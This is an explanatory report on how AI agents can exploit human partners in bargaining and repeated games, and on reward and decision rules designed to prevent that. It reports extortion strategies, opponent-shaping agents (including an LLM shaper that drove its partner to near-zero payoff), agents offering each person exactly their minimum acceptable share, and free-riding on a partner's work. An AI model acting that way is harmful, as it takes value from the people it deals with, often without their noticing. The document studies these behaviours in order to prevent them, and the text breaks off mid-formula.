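# Reward rules that keep AI agents from exploiting their human partners

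## Games, payoffs and what counts as exploiting a partner

An AI agent that bargains, trades or shares a task with a person can sometimes do better by making the person do worse. Researchers in game theory and machine learning have proposed rules to prevent this. Some change the score an agent is trained on, and others restrict its moves once it is in use. One family of rules compares what the person has received so far with what they would have received if the agent had behaved differently. Designers can't observe the second amount, so they estimate it, usually by simulating the person.

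Haggling over a price is a simple example of the problem. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students from a business-school negotiation course bargain with OpenAI's language model GPT-5. In one exercise, the student tried to sell the model a small property. Each side had a private walk-away payoff, the amount it would get if the talks failed. The surplus is how much more the two sides get in total from a deal than from walking away. Only the price was negotiable, so the more of the surplus the model took, the less the student got. Across 68 sessions, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%.

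These figures don't show whether the model exploited the students. A student who accepted a deal presumably did better than by walking away, so by that standard nobody lost anything. Compared with an even split, the average student fell short by about a tenth of the surplus. Perhaps the most natural standard is what the same student would have got from a human buyer, but the experiment didn't measure that, because the human pairs negotiated a job offer instead.

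### One game, played once and played often

The prisoner's dilemma reduces such situations to two choices, cooperate or defect. Two players choose at the same time, without consulting each other. The payoffs below are the most common in the literature, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, a paper on strategies for the game.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
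|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | agent 3, partner 3 | agent 0, partner 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, partner 0 | agent 1, partner 1 |

The agent gets more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), and the same is true for the partner. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Both would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated, so moving to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Defecting on a cooperator is not a Pareto improvement, because the agent gains 2 and the partner loses 3. This lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5, so they would also get less by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating.

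People and agents often interact more than once. In a repeated game, the players face the same choice many times and can react to what happened before. A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Examples are "always defect" and "cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move". A player's cumulative payoff is the sum of what they have received since the start. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, each player's cumulative payoff is 30.

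Repetition makes cooperation possible only if the players do not know how many rounds there will be. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that if both know the number, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. Both defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Cooperating in the round before therefore earns no later reward, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

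Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another one, and that the partner cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects in every later round. An agent that always cooperates has an expected total payoff of 3/(1 − δ). An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more. So an agent that maximises only its own payoff may still cooperate, but here it does so because the partner punishes defection. If the partner always cooperated, the agent would earn 5 every round by defecting.

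In most real work, the situation changes as the parties act. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, models this by adding a state. The state and both parties' actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. Suppose a single defection permanently moves the pair into a state where every payoff is half as large. If the agent defects on a cooperator in the first of ten rounds and both cooperate from then on, the partner ends with 13.5 points instead of 30. Only 3 of the 16.5 lost points come from the round of the defection, so anyone who checks each round separately will miss the rest. There is less evidence from people for these games. *Cooperating with Machines* (2017), which tested a learning algorithm called S#, used only five plain repeated games in its human trials and used stochastic games only between algorithms.

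Reinforcement learning is a standard way to produce a policy. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over time. *Cooperative Agents*, part of an introductory course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains that when the reward is the agent's own payoff and the partner's policy is fixed, training amounts to a search for the best response to that partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to someone who always cooperates is to defect every time. Self-play, in which the agent trains against copies of itself with no human involved, does not guarantee cooperation. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* describes two near-identical copies of one learner that never learned to cooperate in the same game.

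The game is more useful for arithmetic than for testing real agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that the game was probably in language models' training data and that the models' choices change with the wording of the scenario.

### One score or two

What can go wrong depends on how much the parties' interests overlap. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places games on a range from pure common interest, where whatever raises one party's payoff raises the other's, to pure conflict, where one party's gain is always the other's loss. Mixed-motive games, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict, cover the broad middle of the range. Two players with two choices each can face 144 distinct games, counting only how each player ranks the outcomes, and the great majority of these contain some common interest.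 The property sale is also a mixed-motive game, because both sides want a deal and conflict only over the price.

Much research on cooperative agents uses games with a single shared score, such as the card game Hanabi and the video game Overcooked, in which players run a kitchen together. An agent can't gain at its partner's expense in these games because both receive the same score. If the prisoner's dilemma gave each player the sum of their two payoffs, each would receive 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects and 2 when both defect. Cooperating would then give the agent a higher reward than defecting, whatever its partner did.

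An agent can still free-ride. If the human in the kitchen works hard enough to earn most of the points alone, the agent gets most of the score whether it carries plates or stands still, so training gives it little incentive to carry them. The score doesn't measure the person's extra effort. To detect free-riding, designers have to record what each player contributes. In a mixed-motive game, the danger is that the agent takes from its partner, so designers need a record of who receives what. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects interactions to become more mixed-motive as agents deal with many parties instead of a single user.

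### Earning more, harming, failing to help, exploiting

The literature has no settled meaning for "exploitation". In *Fig* (2026), which presents a tool for drawing out agents' behaviour in games, it means gaining an advantage from a loophole or an oversight in the rules, so it needs no victim. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) goes by motive: a player exploits by defecting while expecting the partner to cooperate. That motive lay behind 40.6% of people's defections against AI partners and 29.5% of those against humans. It works for people, who can report their expectations, but it is hard to apply to an agent whose policy may contain no explicit prediction at all. (People do take from machines as well. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found that players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round, although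 humans made every decision.)

Other papers define exploitation in terms of payoffs. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) describes it as one party benefiting more at the expense of the other, who benefits less. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) measures it by the gap between the two payoffs. In one of its simulations, an agent that gave weight to its partner's result kept cooperating while its purely self-regarding partner defected. The gap was 5 points a round, the same as between the 5 and the 0 in the table above.

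A gap in earnings is easy to measure but does not by itself show that one partner exploited the other. In a second *PieArena* exercise, a job negotiation, students averaged 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 averaged 46.2%, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Even if it had been, few would say it was enough to show that the students exploited the model. Some of a gap may also come from concessions that people make willingly. In the bargaining game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), humans made concessions out of fairness norms, while agents built to maximise their surplus pressed hard.

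Equal payoffs can also mislead. *Outlearning extortioners* points out that players earn the same as each other under both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. However, each player earns 2 points less per round under mutual defection. Similarly, a seller who would ordinarily have kept 60% of a surplus is worse off with an even split.

An agent harms its partner when it lowers the partner's payoff, whether or not the agent gains. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists spite and the desire to end up ahead as properties separate from altruism. An agent fails to help when it passes up an action that would have raised the partner's payoff. Harm and failure to help can be hard to tell apart. If an agent defects on a partner who also defects, the partner gets 1 but would have got 5 had the agent cooperated. The agent's defection counts as harm if the baseline is 5, but only as a failure to help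 if the baseline is 1.

Defining exploitation raises the same difficulty, so a usable definition has to state what it compares the partner's payoff with. An agent exploits its partner when it gains by leaving the partner with less than the partner would have received under a stated alternative. The partner's payoff under that alternative is the comparison payoff, and the shortfall is how far the partner's cumulative payoff falls below it. The agent's gain is best judged against the same alternative. Here are four ways ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma might go, judged against two alternatives.

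| Ten rounds | Agent | Partner | Compared with mutual cooperation (30 each) | Compared with mutual defection (10 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 30 | 30 | no exploitation | no exploitation |
| Partner always cooperates, agent defects twice | 34 | 24 | exploitation, shortfall 6 | no exploitation |
| Agent always defects, partner cooperates once and then defects | 14 | 9 | shortfall 21, but the agent loses 16 | exploitation, shortfall 1 |
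| Partner always cooperates, agent always defects | 50 | 0 | exploitation, shortfall 30 | exploitation, shortfall 10 |

In the two middle rows, the verdict depends on which comparison payoff is used. The agent that defects only twice passes the weaker standard by 14 points. By the stricter standard, the agent in the third row exploited its partner in the first round, but over the ten rounds it hurt both sides. Many other comparison payoffs are possible. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025), for example, uses the partner's payoff at an equilibrium where no other equilibrium would be better for both sides. In this game, that payoff is the 1 point a round from mutual defection.

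People may not know when they have been exploited, so asking them may not reveal it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, which allowed comparisons that are almost never possible in real bargaining. The same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when represented by the stronger model, Opus 4.5, and for $38 when represented by the weaker Haiku 4.5. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as the balanced midpoint. This was a pilot with volunteers from one company, and the size of the effect may not carry over, but it is still a good reason not to treat the absence of complaints as evidence of fair treatment.

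*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023) models an agent that works out the smallest share *q* of the total payoff that a person will accept, then plays to give them exactly that share. If *q* is 0.4, the agent keeps 60% and the person goes on playing.

### Rules for play and rules for learning

A designer can use the comparison in a decision rule or a reward rule. A decision rule chooses or blocks the agent's moves during play. A reward rule sets the numerical reward the agent receives in training, and so shapes the policy it learns.

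Suppose a decision rule lets the agent defect only if the partner's cumulative payoff afterwards is still at or above the comparison payoff for the rounds played so far. How well this rule protects the partner depends on the comparison. If it is 3 points a round, the agent can never defect on a partner who always cooperates. If it is 1 point a round, the agent can cooperate in the first round, defect in the next two, and repeat the pattern. After ten rounds it has defected six times and collected 42 points to the partner's 12 without breaking the rule.

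Çelikok and colleagues propose a different kind of decision rule, called imitate-then-commit. The agent first imitates how people behave with one another until it learns what its partner prefers. It then commits to a fixed mix of actions, chosen so that the partner's best reply also gives the partner a high payoff. Their guarantee is mathematical and assumes that partners adapt sensibly to whatever they face. The easiest decision rule to implement is a written instruction, but it may have little effect. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on the prices participants got, after adjusting for higher asking prices.

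Reward rules act only during training, so they can't check an agent's behavior during play. The trained policy may behave differently with partners unlike those it trained with. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) shows the effect of training partners by comparing negotiating agents trained on a selfish reward, which counted their own points, with agents trained on a fair one. Each pair of agents held 388 conversations. Selfish agents that had rarely seen a partner walk away during training tended to exploit the fair ones. When two of these selfish agents met, neither would give way, many talks ended without agreement, and both scored extremely low.

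## Find out how an agent comes to exploit its partner

An agent rewarded only for its own payoff does not necessarily exploit its partner. If the partner learns in the same way, both usually end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs of selfish learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each learner tried small changes to its policy and kept those that raised its own payoff. Only about 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection.

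An agent can exploit a partner only if the partner keeps cooperating on poor terms. The agent can make cooperation the partner's best reply to unfair play, influence what the partner learns, find out how little the partner will accept, or leave shared work to the partner.

### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix how the two players' average payoffs relate, whatever the other player does. Game theorists call the policies that do this zero-determinant strategies. An extortionate one enforces the relation

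agent's payoff − 1 = *k* × (partner's payoff − 1), with *k* greater than 1.

The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection. For every point the partner gets above that level, the agent gets *k* points above it.

An agent can enforce *k* = 3 by looking only at the previous round. It cooperates with probability 9/13 if both players cooperated, and with probability 7/13 if it defected and its partner cooperated. In all other cases, including the first round, it defects.

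A short calculation shows why this works. Let *a* be the long-run share of rounds in which both cooperate, *b* the share in which only the partner defects, and *c* the share in which only the agent defects. The agent cooperates in a share *a* + *b* of all rounds. Under its policy, that share must also equal 9*a*/13 + 7*c*/13, so 4*a* + 13*b* = 7*c*. Now consider the quantity (agent's payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1). It is −4 when both cooperate, −13 when only the partner defects, 7 when only the agent defects and 0 when both defect. Its long-run average is therefore 7*c* − 4*a* − 13*b*, which is zero whatever policy the partner follows.

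Against a partner who always cooperates, the agent cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages 3.73 points a round (41/11) and the partner averages 1.91 (21/11). Even so, no other strategy would earn the partner more. If the partner always defects, so does the agent, and both get 1 point a round. If the partner copies the agent's last move, they eventually both defect in the same round and never cooperate again.

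This is exploitation relative to mutual cooperation, because the partner loses 1.09 points a round and the agent gains 0.73. But the partner still gets 0.91 points a round more than under mutual defection, so it is not exploitation by that baseline.

People may refuse such terms even when they would earn more by accepting. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. Each point in the payoff table was worth 10 euro cents.

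Two of the programs were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning they cooperated in the first round, always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and sometimes cooperated after the student had defected. The reference point for a generous zero-determinant strategy is the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. Under the strongly generous program, when the student's payoff fell below 3, the program's payoff fell below 3 by three times as much.

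| Program | Program's average points a round | Students' average points a round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (*k* = 3) | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| Mild extortion (*k* = 1.5) | 2.08 | 1.65 |
| Mild generosity | 2.35 | 2.60 |
| Strong generosity | 2.37 | 2.80 |

The extortionate programs outscored their partners, but the generous programs earned over 18% more on average than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs. Against strong extortion, cooperating 10 percentage points less often lowered a student's score by about 0.11 points a round and the program's by 0.29.

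The strong extortion program failed to exploit the average student by either comparison in the previous section. Both sides got more than they would have from mutual defection and less than from mutual cooperation. The program still harmed its partners, who got less than half as much as students who played the strongly generous program.

The students may have refused because they had too little time to learn that cooperation would earn them more, or because they cared about fairness. Hilbe and colleagues favour fairness, because the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives, yet students learned to cooperate with them. More than half of the students also said that equality had affected their decisions. But time and knowledge of the partner seem to matter too. When people know they are facing a program and have 500 rounds to learn, strong extortion can earn more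 than strong generosity.

Extortion also pays when the partner has less power to resist. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports on groups in which one player could replace partners. Players who used this power to extort averaged 27.1 cents, against 22.1 cents for those who did not. Their partners averaged 16.1 cents, against 22.1 cents for the partners of players who did not extort. With that second figure as the baseline, this fits the definition of exploitation well. However, players chose whether to extort, so the two sets of groups may have differed in other ways.

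Outside incentives can have a similar effect. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people who extorted earned less from the game itself than generous players did, but a €10 bonus more than made up the difference. The extorters didn't become more cooperative when their partners resisted. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people succeeded at extortion only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation broke down in the other games.

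An agent that designers trained with simulated partners who always choose the reply that earns them the most points would learn that extortion with *k* = 3 earns 3.73 points a round. Extortion earned 1.92 points a round with the German students.

A single defection isn't enough to identify an extortioner, so a designer can look at how often the agent cooperates after each kind of round. An extortioner sometimes defects after mutual cooperation and never cooperates after mutual defection. The designer can also run the agent against many different simulated partners and plot its average payoff against each partner's. If the agent extorts, the points lie close to a straight line that passes through the mutual-defection payoffs, and the agent earns more than its partner everywhere else on the line.

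### Steering what the partner learns

An ordinary learning agent treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. But if the partner is also learning, the agent's actions affect the partner's later policy. Opponent shaping is a family of training methods that account for this effect. Despite the name, the "opponent" can be a partner in a shared task.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes how opponent-shaping methods developed. An early one, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), calculates how the agent's policy will affect the partner's next learning step. It was among the first methods to find the strategy "cooperate first, then copy the partner" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. However, it requires a mathematical model of the partner's policy and looks only one learning step ahead.

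Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) removes both restrictions. It treats each complete game as one move in a longer game. The partner updates its policy after each game, and M-FOS then chooses the agent's policy for the next one. Its reward is the agent's total score over the whole series, so the agent can give up points in early games if this teaches the partner habits that earn the agent more points later.

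M-FOS often learned to extort. The foundation describes a test in which the partner could see the agent's next policy and had time to find a nearly optimal reply. Payoffs were years in prison, one each if both players cooperated and two each if both defected. The M-FOS agent averaged 0.71 years, better than it could have done by cooperating fairly. It answered defection with defection, and usually answered cooperation with cooperation. The two players' payoffs fell almost on a straight line, as the theory of extortion predicts.

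The reward explains this result. A partner who reliably finds the best reply will cooperate with an extortioner, so the agent earns more by extorting than by cooperating fully. When the developers instead rewarded M-FOS for the average payoff of all players, it led every partner they tested to cooperate fully. Two M-FOS agents trained together also cooperated, even though each was rewarded only for its own payoff. The training method made exploitation possible, but whether it occurred depended on the reward and the partner.

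Shaping also works between language models, at least in small games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its policy after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after a series of five games, and its reward was its total over the series. The shaper also received a running count of each combination of moves. The game was a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting on a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5.

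Two ordinary learners ended up defecting on each other and got 1.00 point a round each. When a learner played a shaper, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.10. This is worse for the partner than any extortion, because an extortioner has to leave its partner at least the 1 point available from defecting, which limits the extortioner to 3.67 in this game. The learner fell far below 1 because it kept cooperating with an agent that almost always defected. It counts as exploited whether we compare its score with mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

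The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. The result did not depend on the learner cooperating often at the start. Learners that began by cooperating about a quarter of the time still ended with only 0.07 points a round. To check whether the extra information alone was responsible, an ordinary learner was also given a count of the moves so far in the current game, and both players again ended at 1.00.

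In the game of Chicken, the shaper gained by committing early to going straight. Each player can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3, but if both go straight, each loses 5. Without shaping, either player might end up as the one who swerved, so both averaged 2. The shaper quickly stopped swerving, and the learner adapted by swerving. The shaper averaged 2.98 and the learner 1.01.

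As with M-FOS, the outcome depended on the reward. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, both players learned to cooperate, and the learner got 2.86 a round. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs worked less well, because the stable outcome was then for the shaper to cooperate while the learner defected.

These experiments used a single small model that chose between two moves and couldn't negotiate. They don't show that an agent could do the same to a person. People don't learn by the small, regular updates that the shaper relied on, and the German students were willing to lose money to stop an unfair partner. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists shaping human partners as a question for future work.

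Checking one game at a time can miss shaping, because the agent may seem fair or even kind in the early games. Shaping shows up across games, as the agent cooperates less and less while the partner keeps cooperating. The warning is even clearer if the partner's average payoff falls below what they could secure by always defecting.

### Offering the least a person will accept

An agent can also exploit a partner whose habits never change, if it can work out how little that partner will accept. The ultimatum game is the standard model. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If they reject it, both get nothing. Each person has an acceptance threshold *q*, the smallest share they will take.

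Uncertainty about *q* protects people. If the agent offers slightly too little, it loses everything, but if it offers slightly too much, it loses only the excess. Suppose people's thresholds are spread evenly between zero and half of the sum, and the agent can't tell one person from another. 80% of people would accept an offer of 0.4, which would earn the agent 0.48 on average. Everyone would accept an offer of 0.5, which would earn it 0.50. In this example, the agent's most profitable offer is an even split.

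Now suppose the agent can infer each person's threshold exactly. It offers each person that amount and nobody refuses. The agent's average share rises to 0.75, and the average person's falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The people and the game haven't changed, so the whole loss comes from what the agent has learned about the people. An agent can learn to do this without an explicit theory of thresholds if its training reward is its own payoff and it can see how a person has responded before, because offers just high enough to be accepted bring the most reward.

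*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* applies the same threshold to the total payoff from repeated play. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, if we count only points above the mutual-defection payoff, a person with threshold *q* will tolerate extortion up to *k* = (1 − *q*)/*q*. A threshold of 0.25 gives *k* = 3, and a threshold of 0.4 gives *k* = 1.5. The agent can therefore extort each person up to their limit, but policies that do this are rare. In one calculation with a threshold of 0.4, only about 0.01% of randomly chosen policies met that threshold while giving the agent at least half of the total payoff.

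The model's purpose was to make people fairer, though all the people in it were simulated. Its artificial agents gave more to people who demanded more, and also favoured those who made them generous offers. People then copied those who did well. In some simulations the population became fairer, and in others it stayed selfish. In still others, people demanded so much that they rejected every offer from one another but still accepted the agents' offers. An agent trained only on its own payoff might gain most from people who never raise their demands, perhaps because they meet it only once.

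The sign of this kind of exploitation is that someone who rarely refuses gets a worse deal than someone who often does, although both have the same things to trade. A designer can test for it by pairing the agent with two simulated partners that differ only in their thresholds for refusing. A low refusal rate doesn't rule out exploitation, because an agent that knew people's limits perfectly would never be refused.

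### Leaving the work to the partner

An agent that shares a score with a person can free-ride on the person's effort. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) account for that effort by subtracting a private cost from each player's share of the reward. They measure free-riding as the difference between the two players' costs.

In the simplest example, two players each decide whether to do a job. If at least one does it, both get 1, but each player who does it loses 0.4. A player who works therefore ends up with 0.6, while a player who idles gets 1 if the other works and nothing otherwise. Once the agent has settled into idling, the partner does best to keep working, because 0.6 is better than nothing. As long as the partner works, the agent does best to idle. This is a Nash equilibrium, so training can stop there.

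Whether the lone worker falls short here depends on the comparison payoff. The worker gets 0.6, the same as if both players worked, so comparing with joint effort shows no shortfall. If the players took turns working, each would average 0.8, which is 0.2 more than the lone worker gets in each round.

The proposed remedy is strategic risk aversion, which trains an agent to allow for the possibility that its partner will let it down. The agent judges each of its policies by a pessimistic score:

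score = the minimum, over all possible partner policies, of [agent's expected payoff + distance from the partner's actual policy / τ].

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It stops the agent from assuming the worst about every partner. The number τ sets how risk-averse the agent is, and a larger τ lowers the penalty for imagining a partner who behaves badly. The full method also adds a small reward for randomness.

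Suppose the partner does the job 95% of the time. Working scores 0.6 at any τ, because a player who works gets that amount whatever the partner does. An agent that ignores risk expects 0.95 from idling, so it idles. With τ = 1, idling scores 0.92 and the agent still idles. With τ = 10, idling scores only 0.30, so the agent works.

Qu and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-player games in which both players have the same options and costs. No equilibrium can have a cost difference greater than δ if τ is larger than *C*/δ², where *C* is a constant that depends on the game and on the randomness reward. To halve the guaranteed limit on free-riding, a designer may therefore need four times as much risk aversion. Risk aversion can also raise both players' payoffs. In another example, two robots push an object towards a target and each bears the cost of its own effort. Without risk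 aversion, each pushes only a third of the required amount, so the object stops short. With some risk aversion, both push harder and are better off, but too much makes them waste effort.

Searching through every possible partner would take too long in a larger game, so the training algorithm gives each agent an adversary to train against. The adversary learns to lower the agent's payoff but is penalized for straying from what the real partner does.

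They compared this algorithm with a standard one in a simplified Overcooked kitchen. The team earned 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each player lost 0.2 points for moving and 2 for a collision. Under the standard algorithm, training always ended with one player standing still while the other did the work. With enough risk aversion, both players worked and their payoffs were higher.

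Pairing agents from different training runs shows which ones leave the work to their partners. Such an agent does well with a partner that works, but two of them together leave the job undone. In a grid of scores for every possible pair, good and bad results form a checkerboard pattern. Another test for an agent meant to work with people is to have a simulated partner stop working and see whether the agent takes over.

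Results in other tasks were good, but they were less direct evidence about free-riding. In a game of tag with two chasers, risk-averse agents did slightly worse with the partners they had trained with and much better with new ones. Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of small language models to solve school mathematics problems by debate. The share of problems that both models got right rose from 71.1% to 84.8% for one pair, but only from 60.5% to 62.2% for another. These scores show that the models coped better with unfamiliar partners, but they don't measure how much of the work each model did.

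None of these tests involved people, and there is reason to expect trouble with conscientious partners. The agent's reward still leaves out the burden on the partner, so the agent works only because idling is risky. If the partner in the earlier example does the job 99.9% of the time instead of 95%, the score for idling at τ = 10 rises from 0.30 to 0.69. That is more than the 0.6 for working, so the agent leaves the job to its partner again.

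## Choose the payoff that the partner's result is compared with

Any rule against exploitation has to distinguish taking too much from doing well, so it relies on a comparison payoff even if its wording doesn't mention one. The choice of that payoff determines which conduct the rule forbids. An instruction never to defect first uses the payoff from mutual cooperation. A reward that penalises gaps in earnings, known as inequity aversion, uses an equal split.

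Research on harm has run into the same choice. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what a person received with what they would have received if the agent had taken some default action:

harm = the expected value of max(0, payoff under the default − actual payoff).

The default can also be a policy. For a drug, they suggest a placebo, and for a negligent medical decision, standard clinical practice. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead sets a default level of well-being and counts an event as harmful if it causes an outcome below that level. Its example is an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with a human's diagnosis, which would probably have saved the patient. The hospital replies that using the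 system is the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy are a fair comparison. Even if the two sides agree on every fact, they can disagree about whether the patient was harmed because they use different defaults.

The same comparison can apply to what an agent expected. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that an agent's observed behaviour limits how much harm it can expect a decision to do, relative to a default decision. A designer could therefore ask whether an agent foresaw a shortfall as well as whether one occurred.

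### Ten rounds judged four ways

If a person cooperates in all ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and the agent defects in four, the agent ends with 38 points and the person with 18. Four payoffs are common candidates for the comparison. The last column shows how many times the agent could defect on this person in ten rounds without leaving them short of each payoff.

| Comparison | Person's comparison payoff after *t* rounds | After ten rounds | The person's 18 points | Defections allowed |
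|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | *t* | 10 | 8 above, no exploitation | 6 |
| Mutual cooperation | 3*t* | 30 | 12 below, exploitation | 0 |
| Equal split | half of both players' actual total | 28 | 10 below, exploitation | 0 |
| Typical human who cooperates in a share *p* of rounds | 3*pt* | 15 if *p* = 1/2 | 3 above, no exploitation | 5 |

The agent gained by both standards under which its play counts as exploitation. It earned 8 points more than it would have under mutual cooperation and 10 more than half of the total. A human stand-in who defected five times would have collected 40 points, so by the last standard the agent was slightly more generous than a typical person.

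The payoff from **mutual defection** is a floor that the person can secure alone. Someone who always defects gets at least 1 point a round whatever the agent does, so a person who ends with less would have done better never to cooperate. A designer can calculate this floor from just the payoff table. But using it as the standard lets the agent keep nearly everything that cooperation adds. The extortioner with *k* = 3 leaves a steady cooperator 1.91 points a round, well above this floor. In a negotiation, the walk-away payoff is an equally weak floor.

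Comparing the person's result with **mutual cooperation** protects a cooperative person from the first defection onwards and uses the outcome with the highest total payoff as the standard. However, the comparison assumes that both parties had acted differently, not just the agent. If both defect for ten rounds, the person ends up 20 points short of mutual cooperation, partly through their own choices. The agent is also 20 points short, so this isn't exploitation, but a reward that penalised only the person's shortfall would still punish the agent for defending itself. The comparison also works only if there is a single cooperative outcome. In a property sale, every price that both sides accept produces the same total surplus, so mutual cooperation doesn't determine which price to use as the standard.

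A designer can read an **equal split** from the record without working out what would have happened otherwise. The players could also have reached the 28 points through six rounds of mutual cooperation and two lone defections each. But mutual defection produces an equal split as easily as mutual cooperation does, and an agent can close a gap by throwing away its own points. A designer can also easily choose the wrong thing to split equally. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, people tended to propose trades that were fair in the number of chips exchanged. If two traders value the chips differently, an even exchange can give them very uneven payoffs.

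The **typical human** standard matches a common complaint, that a person would have treated them better. An agent can also meet it by treating its partner as well as people typically do. Designers usually have to estimate the payoff by simulating a human in the agent's place, and the estimate depends heavily on whose behaviour they copy. The German students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment cooperated about a third of the time with extortionate programs and two-thirds of the time with generous ones. If the simulated human cooperated at the first rate, the person in the example would have received about 10 points. At the second rate, the person would have received about 20, and the agent would then be judged exploitative. The second figure is probably the better guide, since the person in the example is cooperative.

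A human standard also carries over human faults. If most traders cheat, an agent that cheats as often as they do will pass. Beckers and colleagues describe an extreme case of harm that would have happened anyway, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake when rebels were about to kill everyone in it. The drone still seems to have harmed the refugees. A simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened gets such cases wrong, and Beckers and colleagues designed their definition to deal with them.

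### Averages can hide people who lose

The 15 points that a typical human gives a steady cooperator is an average, and very different groups of people can produce it. In one group, everyone tosses a coin each round to decide whether to cooperate. In another, half the people always cooperate and half always defect. The agent that left the person with 18 points looks 3 points better than either group.

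The chance that a stand-in would have given the person more than 18 points is about 17% in the first group and 50% in the second. Richens and colleagues' formula puts the expected harm at 0.7 points in the first group and 6 in the second. In the second group, the agent takes 12 points from people who would have met a cooperator and gives 18 to people who would have met a defector. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the two measures the harm rate and the harm value, and warns that both can be large even when an action has the better average.

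Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But the first kills no one, while 10% of all patients given the second die from it when they would have lived untreated. They prove that the difference in average payoff between an action and the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. An agent that maximises the average is therefore indifferent between two actions if the second adds as much harm as benefit.

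The designer of a rule against exploitation has to decide whether gains to one person can make up for losses to another. If they can't, the designer should calculate each person's shortfall before averaging, and count the shortfall as zero for anyone who came out ahead.

### Altruistic regret

In game theory, regret usually measures how much more a player could have earned. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, turned this around to measure what an AI agent costs its partner. The altruistic regret over *T* rounds is

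*T* × *e* − the partner's cumulative payoff,

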